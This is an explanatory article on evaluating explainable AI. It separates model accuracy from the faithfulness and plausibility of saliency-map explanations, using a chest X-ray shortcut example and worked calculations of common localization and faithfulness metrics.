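# Telling Model Performance from Explanation Quality When Evaluating Explainable AI

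## What is measured when an explainable AI system is evaluated?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Interest in it rose with deep neural networks, which often predict well but rely on millions of learned parameters that nobody can interpret directly. Such models now contribute to medical diagnoses, loan decisions and jail sentences, and some laws require those who make such decisions to give information about the reasoning behind them.

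An explainable AI system has two tasks. The AI task is what people built the model to do, such as classifying an image. The explainability task is to show how the model reached its output. Researchers can judge the AI task against real-world facts or human-supplied labels, but they have to judge the explainability task against the model's own decision process and what the user needs the explanation for. A system can do one task well and the other badly, so a score for the system means little unless readers know which task it measures.

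### The parts of the system

A model f takes an input x and produces a prediction f(x). An explainer E is a procedure that takes the model and the input and produces an explanation e = E(f, x).

Many explainers are post-hoc, meaning that they are separate procedures applied to a model after it has been trained. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used one, LIME, among the standard methods. To explain how a model f classified an image x, LIME cuts the image into patches, blacks out random selections of them and runs f on each altered copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, and that model's weights estimate how much each patch mattered to f(x). Laid over the image, the weights form a saliency map, an array in the shape of the image that scores how much each pixel or region mattered. LIME needs no access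 to the inside of f.

An intrinsically interpretable model supplies the explanation through its own structure. For example, a small decision tree might check whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees and then whether their oxygen level is below some threshold. The path the patient's data take through the tree is both the computation and the explanation. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that even here something has to mediate between the model and the user, because somebody must still pick out the path or say what a coefficient means. E is therefore smaller in these models, but still present.

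### A chest X-ray with a marker in the corner

Suppose a team trains a classifier to detect lung lesions in chest X-rays. The images come from two hospitals. One is a specialist centre where most patients have lesions, and its machine prints a small marker in the corner of every image. The classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting either the lesions or the marker. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not the intended reason for the prediction. The team does not know what the classifier uses. An explainer draws a saliency map over each image, and the team looks at where the map is bright.

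| What f relies on | Where the map is bright | Map agrees with a radiologist's outline of the lesion | Map agrees with what f did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion | Yes | Yes |
| Lesion | Corner | No | No |
| Marker | Corner | No | Yes |
| Marker | Lesion | Yes | No |

On new images from the same two hospitals, accuracy could be high in all four cases. The team cannot use the maps to tell all four apart either. A map that is bright on the lesion looks the same whether f used the lesion or E highlighted it even though f used the marker. A map that is bright in the corner may come from a bad model with an accurate map, or a good model with a broken explainer.

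The example is hypothetical, but a similar one is often used in the literature. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, discuss a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A map that highlights the snow would overlap poorly with an outline of the animal, yet it would correctly show the reasoning of a bad classifier. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, draw the same four combinations for a bird classifier, and mark only the case of a sound model with a faithful map as one where judging by looks leads to the right conclusion. That is slightly too strict, because a viewer who took the bright corner as evidence against the model, and not against the map, would also be right, though only by guessing.

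### What the scores measure

Papers on explainable AI report many scores under many names. Most of them fall under seven headings, which the X-ray example makes concrete.

- Accuracy is the share of X-rays for which f(x) agrees with the true diagnosis. Delete every saliency map and the figure stays the same.
- A localization score is the overlap between the bright area of the map and a region that people marked, such as the radiologist's outline of the lesion.
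- Faithfulness is how accurately e reflects what f actually did to reach f(x). Many tests of it blank out the regions that the map ranks highest and record how far the model's output moves.
- Plausibility is how convincing people find e, or how closely e matches what people annotated beforehand as the right reason. Researchers can ask people to rate the maps, but for images they more often compute a localization score and let it stand in for the ratings.
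- Robustness is the degree to which e stays the same when x changes slightly and f(x) does not. A map that jumps from the lung to the corner after a little added noise does badly. Whoever runs the test should first check that the prediction held, since a different prediction ought to come with a different map.
- Complexity is the size of e: the number of highlighted patches, say, or of steps in a decision path. Smaller usually counts as better, because people can take in only so much at once. A map with a single bright pixel would do superbly.
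- Usefulness is whether people do some task better with e than without it, for instance whether radiologists who see the map overrule the model more often when it is wrong. Experimenters typically compare the time that people take and the decisions they reach.

Accuracy is the only one of these measures that does not depend on E. The others all depend on e, and because e = E(f, x), a change in the model can change them even if the explainer stays the same.

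Researchers partly disagree about how the scores depend on one another. Pinto and Paquette hold that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that people can understand an explanation only if it is plausible. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, reply in effect that plausibility is sufficient for understanding but not necessary. The X-ray example supports them on this point. A radiologist would not accept a hospital marker as a reason to diagnose a lesion, but would understand from a map with a bright corner what might have gone wrong.

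### Where the distinction comes from

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about models that process language, is the usual reference for separating faithfulness from plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They credit the distinction to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. Their own contribution was to argue that confusing the two properties does harm, and to set out rules for keeping them apart.

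In some systems, a second component trained on justifications that people wrote produces a sentence justifying each prediction. The component learns to write sentences that read well, but nothing ensures that they describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge uses such a system to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, because the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning and acts on it.

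Their rules follow from this. Researchers should say which property they are testing. They should keep human judgement of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They should also keep out human-provided correct answers, because explanations of wrong predictions have to be as faithful as explanations of right ones. In the X-ray case, the radiologist's outline records where the lesion is, not what f used. The argument assumes that nobody knows the model's reasoning in advance. That is true of most models in use, though researchers can sometimes build a test case by planting the decisive feature themselves.

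Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure how faithful an explainer is, and for which tasks or inputs, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input where the explanation departs from what the model did.

In September 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NISTIR 8312, a report by Phillips and colleagues that names four principles for explainable systems. One of them is "explanation accuracy", which means that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the process behind it. The report distinguishes this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is correct. An explanation may or may not describe how the system reached its decision, regardless of whether that decision is correct. Phillips and colleagues noted that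 standard measures existed for decision accuracy, while researchers were still developing measures for explanation accuracy.

Like an AI model, a person can be very good at a task and wrong about how they do it. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for selections they had never made. People also misreport which facial features they use to identify someone.

Jacovi and Goldberg guard against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Both are properties of e, and a researcher may measure one and report the other. NIST guards against crediting or blaming E for decision accuracy, which is a property of f. In the X-ray example, a high localization score could lead a researcher to make both mistakes. NIST's concern predates both documents, since Nauta and colleagues cite Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec for the observation that an explanation's correctness and a model's accuracy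 may vary independently.

### How often papers test agreement with human expectations

In the best-known review, Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model. They recorded how each paper evaluated its explanations, using a list of twelve properties that included "Correctness", which corresponds to faithfulness, and "Coherence", which corresponds to plausibility. Of the 312 papers, 181 (58%) included a quantitative test. Jin, Li and Hamarneh report from the same review that 68 of those 181 papers (37.6%) tested plausibility, more than tested any other property. Seventy-three papers measured only one property, often Coherence.

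Another 33% of the 312 papers (about 103) offered only anecdotal evidence, which in practice means showing a few examples that look reasonable, a plausibility check by eye. These and the 68 together make up roughly 55% of all the method papers, and all of them relied at least partly on whether explanations matched what people expected to see.

These figures show how common the practice was, but they do not show that all these researchers were confused, because measuring plausibility is not a mistake if it is reported as plausibility. The evidence for confusion is thinner and comes from reading individual papers. Jacovi and Goldberg judged that most work did not name the property being tested. Their examples of papers that conflate plausibility with faithfulness include Lundberg and Lee (2017), which introduced SHAP, one of the most widely used explainers.

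Nobody seems to have repeated the count in a comparable way for later papers. The closest is a survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 56% of the papers, the authors claimed to have evaluated faithfulness. This suggests that researchers have accepted the criticism, at least in the terms they use. But the survey did not check whether the tests measured faithfulness, and its authors verified the language model's answers on only 25 samples, agreeing with 88% of them. The 56% is also not comparable with the 37.6%, which is a share of quantitatively tested methods and concerns a different property.

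Evaluation practice looks less settled outside the conference papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and made up of volunteers.

Tests of usefulness are rarer still. User studies appeared in 22% of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved domain experts. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their newer set. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a far lower figure, 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers). Its search covered a much wider literature and picked out candidates by explicit terms such as "user experiments", so it probably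 missed some studies.

One difficulty is that papers use "fidelity" in different senses. Nauta and colleagues use it for the rate at which an explanation, when run as a model itself, gives the same outputs as f. They warn that this is not faithfulness, since two models can produce the same outputs by different processes. Jin, Li and Hamarneh list "fidelity" as another name for faithfulness, and Dembinsky and colleagues also use it that way. A reader who sees a fidelity score of 95% therefore has to check which sense is meant.

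The same kind of test can measure plausibility or fidelity, depending on the data. Dembinsky and colleagues gathered 362 publications that proposed ways to score explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 sources, compares explanations with a "ground truth" from an annotated or synthetic dataset, and they classify it under both plausibility and fidelity. A radiologist's outline represents a human expectation, so matching it indicates plausibility, whereas a synthetic image can contain a feature that its designers know the model must use, so matching that feature indicates fidelity, even though the computation may be identical.

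In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found recurring complaints that researchers introduce metrics without saying which property they target and use the same name for different calculations. They propose that every new metric come with a short card stating the target property, the assumptions, and how a method could score well without improving that property. They concede that a card cannot settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same thing as "fidelity" in another.

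## How can one tell whether a metric judges the model or the explanation?

The name of a metric is a poor guide to what it judges, since papers use "fidelity" in two senses and the same overlap formula can measure plausibility or faithfulness. Three questions work better:

1. What counts as the correct answer: the world and human labels, or the model's own decision process?
2. What moves the score when someone swaps the explainer E and keeps the model f, or swaps f and keeps E?
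3. What would anyone use the number for?

The first question does most of the work, and in some common cases the second is no help without it.

### The correct answer

Accuracy compares the model's prediction with the true diagnosis, and a localization score compares the explanation with the radiologist's outline. Neither the diagnosis nor the outline depends on what happens inside the model f. A deletion score tests faithfulness by blanking out the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far the model's own output falls.

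One can quickly check any metric that takes an explanation as input by keeping the explanation, swapping the model and computing the score again. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) turn this check into a requirement called "model relativism", under which a metric should not always rank the same explanation highest when the model changes. Overlap with the radiologist's outline fails this test, because a map that is bright on the lesion scores equally well whether the classifier used the lesion or the marker. Many metrics fail by construction. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 13 of the 41 groups of metrics use only the explanation and the raw input, and never run the model.

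Even a metric whose correct answer comes from the model can be too coarse. Rawal and colleagues consider a linear model with two inputs, whose weights serve as the correct explanation. Several common metrics check only whether the explanation ranks the inputs correctly or gives them the right sign. These metrics do not distinguish a model with weights 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights 0.99 and 0.98, although the second input hardly matters in the former and matters almost as much as the first input in the latter.

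Their alternative, AXE, takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how well those inputs alone predict f(x). A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), tests AXE against "fairwashing", in which someone substitutes a model that makes identical predictions but misleads the explainer, for instance to hide the use of race or another protected attribute. AXE detected fairwashing every time in these tests. One weakness of AXE is that an input f doesn't use can still predict f(x) if it correlates with one that f does use.

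### One formula, two targets

A surrogate is a small, readable model that someone trains to imitate a black box. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, describe the usual measure of its quality, the percentage of cases in which surrogate and black box make the same prediction. As a formula, for a surrogate s, a target t and n cases:

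agreement(s, t) = (number of cases where s(x) = t(x)) / n

This is accuracy if t is the true label, and fidelity (in the sense of matching outputs) if t is the black box's output.

Suppose a black box classifies ten chest X-rays as showing a lesion (L) or none (N), and two decision trees imitate it.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Agrees with truth | Agrees with black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
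| Truth | L | L | L | L | L | N | N | N | N | N | – | 8/10 |
| Black box | L | L | L | L | N | N | N | N | N | L | 8/10 | – |
| Tree A | N | L | L | L | L | N | N | N | N | N | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Tree B | L | L | L | L | N | L | N | N | N | L | 7/10 | 9/10 |

Tree A is a more accurate classifier than the black box, but tree B is a better explanation of it. Tree A gets cases 5 and 10 right, and because the black box got them wrong, tree A loses a point for each when it is scored as an explanation. A hospital that wants to replace the black box should therefore prefer tree A, while an auditor who wants to know how the black box behaves should prefer tree B, which reproduces both mistakes.

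The two scores can differ only on cases that the black box gets wrong, so the gap between them is never larger than the black box's error rate, here two cases in ten. If the black box is 99% accurate, a paper could report one score as the other and be off by at most one percentage point, so a reader could not detect the mistake from the numbers alone.

### Swapping the model and the explainer

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) address the second question in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect occurs when many models perform equally well on the same data but solve the task differently. An explanation that scores the importance of input features depends on the model, the input and the method, so they sort comparisons of explanations by which of these stay the same.

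| Model | Input | Method | What a difference between explanations shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The method does not repeat itself (numerical instability) |
| Different | Same | Same | The models solve the task differently (solution diversity) |
| Same | Same | Different | The methods contradict each other (the disagreement problem) |

They leave out the comparison where both the model and the explanation method differ, because nobody could tell which one caused a difference.

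To apply the scheme, Müller and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news articles. Within each dataset, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept those within 5% of the best accuracy, which left groups of networks with nearly indistinguishable outputs. Even so, the same explanation method often gave very different results for the same input on different networks. The five methods also disagreed on the same network, and no pair consistently disagreed the most.

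The repeat run in the first row of the table is easy to skip, but it should be done before the other tests. LIME and several similar methods use random sampling, so two runs on the same model and input can differ. Müller and colleagues found that some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples as others before the explanations became stable, and that the default settings of a popular software library were too low for many of them. Without a repeat run, an experimenter may mistake this noise for the effect of a swap.

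These experiments measured how much explanations differ, not how good they are. Two networks may have different explanations that are each correct for their own network. A table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each explainer is needed to see how swapping either one changes the score.

Jia, Frank and colleagues published such tables for seven image classifiers and four explainers in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. One dataset has photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and the other has photographs with and without kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. Their measure of "explanation quality" is the chance that a pixel inside the area people marked gets a higher value on the map than a pixel outside it, so a random map scores 0.5.

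On the bird photographs, the models' average scores across the four explainers ranged from 0.54 for AlexNet to 0.67 for ResNet-50, while the explainers' average scores across the seven models ranged only from 0.62 to 0.64. Jia and colleagues did not break the variation down further, but their figures imply that about 69% of it lies between models, 4% between explainers and 27% in particular pairings of the two. The conifer photographs show a similar pattern. So the score that Jia and colleagues call explanation quality depended mostly on which network they used.

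The exact shares depend on the selection. All four explainers use the model's gradients, and the choice of explainer might have mattered more in a more varied set. The model's effect on the score also depends on the explainer it is paired with. The explainer GradientShap scored between 0.62 and 0.65 on every model, while Guided GradCAM ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. An experimenter who used only GradientShap would have concluded that the choice of model hardly affects the score.

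Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, built a more extreme model swap. They took a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose exact explanation is known because each pixel contributes its value times a weight to a digit's score. They then gave the top left pixel the same large weight for all ten digits. This raised every digit's score equally, so the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing game, a localization score based on whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the marked area, fell from 100% to 0%.

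The explainer was the same throughout, and Wang and Wang conclude that a mismatch between explanations and human expectations comes from the model. Whether that holds depends on what the map is supposed to explain. It holds for the score for one digit, but is less clear for the decision, because the corner pixel adds equally to all ten scores and doesn't affect which digit the model chooses. An explainer that reported the difference between the scores for 7 and 1 would have left the corner dark.

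### The causal diagram

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, an early version of their paper on plausibility, asked researchers to state whether each metric concerns the AI task or the explainability task. A later version backs this up with a causal diagram, which in outline is:

model → explanation ← explainer

explanation → plausibility

Each arrow means "affects", so a plausibility score depends on both the model and the explainer. Jin and colleagues compare the explainer to the lenses of a telescope, which reveal distant objects but do not produce them.

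When developers try to raise plausibility, the effect depends on whether they change the model, the explainer, or both. If the explainer is a fixed procedure and only the model learns, the model may come to use the features that people use. This may improve the model, but it doesn't change the explainer. If the model is fixed and developers train or choose the explainer, they get maps that look right whether or not the prediction is right. If both change, the two effects can mix.

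On this account, when the model is fixed, any difference in plausibility comes from the explainer, so a reader who relied on swaps alone might count plausibility as a good test of explainers. A deletion score behaves the same way. It changes with the explainer, because a new map blanks out different pixels, and with the model, because a new model leads to a new map and reacts differently to blanked-out pixels. As Markus and colleagues note, tests that directly measure an attribution method's performance cannot separate it from the model's performance. Localization and deletion scores therefore give the same results in the swap test. Only the first question distinguishes them, because the answer comes from the outline for localization and from the model for deletion.

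Carefully controlling the settings does not remove this problem. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares explainers across two families of image model, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with every metric configured identically. This rules out differences in settings, a common source of conflicting results. But a difference in scores between the two families could still mean either that the maps are less faithful for one family or that this family is more robust to damaged images.

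Jin and colleagues also infer from the diagram that plausibility and faithfulness are independent given the explanation. This is trivially true, because once the map and the outline are fixed, their overlap is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The inference does not show whether the two properties are correlated across explanations, which is what an evaluator would want to know.

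Whether an explanation highlights the lesion and whether it is right about the model can be correlated in either direction. For example, an explainer tested on 100 X-rays might be right about the model 90% of the time, both when the model used the lesion and when it used the marker. When the explainer is wrong, it highlights the one the model didn't use.

| Model uses the lesion in | Maps bright on the lesion: share that are faithful | Maps bright in the corner: share that are faithful |
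|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 images | 72 of 74 (97%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| 50 of 100 images | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| 20 of 100 images | 18 of 26 (69%) | 72 of 74 (97%) |

A plausible map is more likely to be faithful if the model mostly reasons as a radiologist would, and less likely if it mostly relies on the marker. Plausibility is uninformative about faithfulness only in the middle row. Jin and colleagues are still right that plausibility cannot stand in for faithfulness, but the reason is that evaluators seldom know which row describes their model.

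### What the number is for

Some metrics, such as sparsity, have no correct value. An explanation that highlights three patches is not more correct than one that highlights ten, so sparsity measures quality only if it makes the explanation more useful to a reader.

The intended use also determines whether to evaluate the model or the explanation, as with the two trees. Markus and colleagues list three reasons for wanting an explanation: to check that a model has other desirable properties, such as fairness; to justify decisions to colleagues and patients; and to learn something new from the model. The first and third clearly require an account of what the model did. If the goal is instead to choose which of several models to deploy, a score that mixes model and explainer may be good enough, as long as nobody cites it as evidence of the explainer's quality.

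### Nine common metrics

The table applies the three questions to metrics that papers often report. Four of them need a short definition:

- Calibration is whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all diagnoses given with 70% confidence, about 70% prove correct.
- IoU, or intersection over union, is a localization score: the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the area that either covers.
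- In a parameter-randomization test, experimenters replace the model's trained weights with random ones and check that the explanation changes.
- Simulatability is how well people can predict the model's output from the explanation.

| Metric | Correct answer | Moves if only E changes? | Moves if only f changes? | Main use | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | True label | No | Yes | Choosing a model | Model |
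| Calibration | How often predictions prove right | No | Yes | Deciding how far to rely on stated confidence | Model |
| IoU of the map | Human outline | Yes | Yes | Checking whether the map finds the object | Mixed: how well model and explainer together match people |
| Deletion score | Model's response to missing pixels | Yes | Yes | Choosing an explainer for one model | Explanation if the model is fixed; mixed across models |
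| Parameter-randomization test | A different map once the weights are random | Yes | Yes; the test is itself a model swap | Rejecting explainers that ignore the model | Explainer |
| Sparsity | None | Yes | Yes | Saving the reader effort | Form of the explanation |
| Robustness | The same map for nearly the same input | Yes | Yes | Avoiding erratic explanations | Mixed |
| Simulatability | Model's output | Yes | Yes | Helping people anticipate the model | Mixed: explanation, model and people |
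| Team accuracy | True label | Yes | Yes | Deciding whether to deploy the whole system | Mixed: model, explanation and people |

Seven of the nine metrics change under both swaps, so the two swap columns mainly separate accuracy and calibration from the others. The column for the correct answer divides those seven into groups.

Robustness depends on both the model and the explanation, because a map can be unstable when the model itself is unstable. Suppose a little noise makes the classifier switch from relying on the lesion to relying on the marker, while the diagnosis stays the same. A faithful map then has to change too, so it will score badly on robustness. Simulatability also depends on both, because some models are easier to predict than others. If a classifier outputs "no lesion" 95% of the time, people can guess its output without an explanation, so an experimenter needs to compare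 their guesses with and without one.

The parameter-randomization test comes closest to judging the explainer alone. It catches explainers whose output does not depend on the model. Wang and Wang give the example of an edge detector, which traces the outlines of objects in an image. It would do well at the pointing game, but it would draw the same outlines whatever weights the model had. Passing the test proves little, however, since an explainer that produced random noise would also give a different map each time. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that tests that alter the model are useful for comparing explanation methods, but do not show how good an explanation is in the setting where people will use it.

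### Composite scores

Some researchers add the two kinds of score together. Jia and colleagues rate a model by

score(f) = α · accuracy + (1 − α) · explanation quality

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user picks. With α = 0.5, a model with accuracy 0.90 and explanation quality 0.60 scores 0.75, and so does a model with 0.80 and 0.70. If a new version of a system scores higher than the old one, the total does not reveal whether its predictions or its maps improved. And because the second term depends on the model as well as the explainer, a change in the model alone can move both terms at once.

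The weight α can also change which model scores higher overall. On the bird photographs with Guided GradCAM, Inception-V3 has an accuracy of 0.765 and an explanation quality of 0.662, while ResNet-50 has 0.758 and 0.681. Inception-V3 scores higher if α is above about 0.73, and ResNet-50 scores higher if it is below. The data give no basis for choosing α, and the two terms are on different scales, since a random map has an explanation quality of 0.5 while random guessing among 200 kinds of bird has an accuracy of 0.005.

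Jia and colleagues had a reasonable purpose for the composite, which was to choose the best of 50 versions of a network, saved at successive points in its training, when few labelled images were available. They reasoned that a version that bases its predictions on the tree is more likely to do well on new photographs than one that happens to score well on a small sample. In an experiment on the conifer photographs, at least one mixture of the two terms picked out a more accurate version than accuracy alone did for six of the seven networks. The gains were all below one percentage point and are probably somewhat overstated, because they come from the best of several values of α, chosen after the test results were known.

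The third question has a clear answer here. Jia and colleagues used the maps to find a model that classifies better, so the composite was used to judge the model, even though half of its formula is called explanation quality. The wider claim that accuracy and explanation quality are strongly correlated needs more caution. The eight correlations across the seven networks ranged from 0.52 to 0.79, but with seven points a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one did. Correlations over the course of training were positive for every network, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that improve with training will rise together.

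Separate scores are more informative, especially when they conflict. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) examines a training method that rewards an image model for producing consistent saliency maps. Localization scores rose, but three tests that insert or remove pixels gave conflicting results on whether the new model or the old one was better. The paper recommends reporting such conflicts rather than drawing a single favourable conclusion, and directly measuring the property the training was meant to improve, in this case consistency.

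### Interpretation as a way to evaluate models

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpreting a model should itself count as evaluating it, which seems to conflict with judging the model and the explanation separately. Their reason is that two models can behave identically on every test although one computes the answer soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. An account of how the models work could reveal this difference when test scores cannot. Interpretation could trace a known failure to its cause, expose faulty reasoning behind a correct output, or predict failures that no test has yet covered.

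However, their argument applies only if people can trust the interpretation, which Lee and colleagues say requires its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They illustrate the difficulty with a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and a researcher finds a neuron that drives the choice of the masculine form. The neuron may respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person being male, which would not. The training data fit both interpretations, so only new cases, such as a man who is not a doctor, can show which is correct.

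Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards, and none meets all three. The attention weights inside language models meet none, though some researchers read them as a record of which words mattered. Concept bottleneck models first predict human-named concepts, then derive the label from them. They produce falsifiable claims but do not predict future failures.

So the two positions are compatible, but someone has to evaluate the explainer before using it to evaluate the model. The earlier figures show how much the explainer's accuracy matters. If the classifier uses the marker in 20 of 100 images and the explainer is right 90% of the time, the classifier used the marker in 18 of the 26 images whose maps show a bright corner, or 69%. If the explainer is right only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 12 of 44, or 27%, and most of the maps that seem to expose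 a shortcut are false alarms.

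## Why are localization scores said to measure the model?

A localization score compares a saliency map with a region that people marked. Jin, Li and Hamarneh say researchers may report this score as a measure of a model's performance, but not of an explainer's. Whether they are right depends partly on what the score computes.

### Four formulas on one image

Let G be the set of pixels inside the human outline, K the number of pixels in G, and R(p) the relevance (brightness) that the map gives to pixel p. Four measures are common. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) describes the last three.

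- **Intersection over union (IoU)** requires a cut-off that turns the map into a bright region B. IoU = |B ∩ G| / |B ∪ G|.
- **Pointing game** = 1 if the brightest pixel lies in G and 0 if it does not, averaged over all images.
- **Relevance mass accuracy** = (sum of R(p) inside G) / (sum of R(p) over the whole image).
- **Relevance rank accuracy** = (number of the K brightest pixels that lie in G) / K.

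Suppose a chest X-ray is 10 pixels wide and 10 high, with a 10-pixel lesion and a 10-pixel hospital marker in the corner. An explainer produces this map:

| Pixels | Number | Relevance of each | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter part of the lesion | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Dimmer part of the lesion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Brightest part of the marker | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Everything else | 86 | 1 | 86 |
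| Whole image | 100 | – | 180 |

The brightest pixels are in the marker, so the pointing game gives 0. Relevance mass accuracy is 54/180, or 0.30. Of the ten brightest pixels, four are in the marker and six are in the lesion, so relevance rank accuracy is 0.60. For IoU, a cut-off at half the maximum relevance keeps those same ten pixels. Their intersection with the lesion is six pixels and their union with it is 14, so IoU is 6/14, or 0.43. Lowering the cut-off to 3 expands the bright region to 14 pixels, including the whole lesion, and raises IoU to 10/14, or 0.71.

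One map can therefore score anything from 0 to 0.71. The pointing game uses only one pixel, while relevance mass accuracy penalizes the faint background, which holds almost half the relevance here. IoU also penalizes a map for failing to highlight part of the lesion. If the model used only four of the lesion's ten pixels and the map highlighted exactly those four, the pointing game and relevance mass accuracy would give perfect scores, but IoU would be 0.40.

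The score an uninformative map gets depends on the size of the outline. The lesion covers 10% of this image, so a map that ranks pixels at random averages 0.10 on the pointing game and on relevance rank accuracy, and a map that gives every pixel equal relevance gets 0.10 on relevance mass accuracy. With a one-pixel outline, all three scores would be 0.01.

### The argument from 2023

In the May 2023 version of *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin and colleagues ask how an explanation differs from the output of a model that locates objects. Both may be a heatmap over an image, and researchers often score both with IoU. Jin and colleagues argue from three premises that locating objects well does not make a model explainable.

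Localization scores compare an explanation with a human mask, so they measure plausibility, and other researchers mostly agree. Akhtar notes that an explainer that always favoured the foreground would score higher whatever the model did. His table of metrics gives the pointing game the top rating for localization and none for fidelity to the model. Yet he introduces these metrics by saying that an accurate explanation must give high relevance to the object, which is true only if the model used the object.

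Some models are built to outline objects, and developers train some classifiers to attend to marked regions so that they do not learn shortcuts. In both cases, locating things is part of the model's task, so more accurate localization means the model performs better.

Jin and colleagues assume that nobody wants an explanation merely to get a location. In their view, people want to understand the model, check a prediction or find a bias, and a location only helps them do that. They give no evidence for this, and there seem to be counterexamples. A radiologist might look at the map just to find a small lesion faster. They could reply that this radiologist is using the system as a lesion finder and does not care how the classifier reached its diagnosis. That reply works, but it makes the premise nearly true by definition, because any use that needs only a location then counts as part of the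 AI task.

Jin and colleagues conclude that localization may count as a measure of an AI model's performance but not of an explainer's. Anyone who offers a location as an explanation must show separately that it faithfully represents the model's decision process. If they also claim that it helps people verify predictions, they must test that claim too.

Localization scores compare an explanation with a region that people marked. That is enough to conclude that the scores don't measure explanation quality, unless experimenters have arranged for the model to use that region.

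If a model outlines a tumour itself, comparing its outline with a radiologist's tests the model. But if the outline comes from a post-hoc map of a classifier, the score also depends on the explanation method.

### What the later versions changed

The 2024 revision discusses the problem under the heading "Entanglement between AI and XAI assessment". The 2025 version treats overlap with a human mask as one way to measure plausibility.

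The 2023 version rejected plausibility as a direct goal for explainers. In 2025, Jin and colleagues added that choosing the explainer with the highest plausibility score is also a form of optimization. This extends the objection to ordinary benchmarks, in which researchers rank existing saliency methods by overlap without training anything.

Jin and colleagues also reject the argument that human masks are an indirect standard for explainers. That argument holds that an explainer gets its information from the model, which gets its information from training data that people labelled. They reply that a model never fully captures its training data or human knowledge. For example, the radiologists who labelled the X-rays did not use the hospital marker, but the classifier might. An explainer that aims to match the radiologists' outlines is predicting what a person would say rather than reporting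 what the classifier did.

Both the 2023 and the 2025 versions still use overlap as an intermediate step. A researcher can check whether overlap is higher when the prediction is correct than when it is wrong, rather than just whether it is high. If so, a doctor could treat a strange-looking map as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

### The four cases with scores

In the X-ray example, the model may use the lesion or the marker, and the explainer may or may not be faithful. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every map has ten equally bright pixels and is dark elsewhere, and an unfaithful explainer highlights whichever object the model did not use. All four formulas then give the same score.

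| Model uses | Explainer | Map is bright on | Score | Correct verdict on the model? | Correct verdict on the explainer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Faithful | Lesion | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Lesion | Unfaithful | Marker | 0 | No | Yes |
| Marker | Faithful | Marker | 0 | Yes | No |
| Marker | Unfaithful | Lesion | 1 | No | No |

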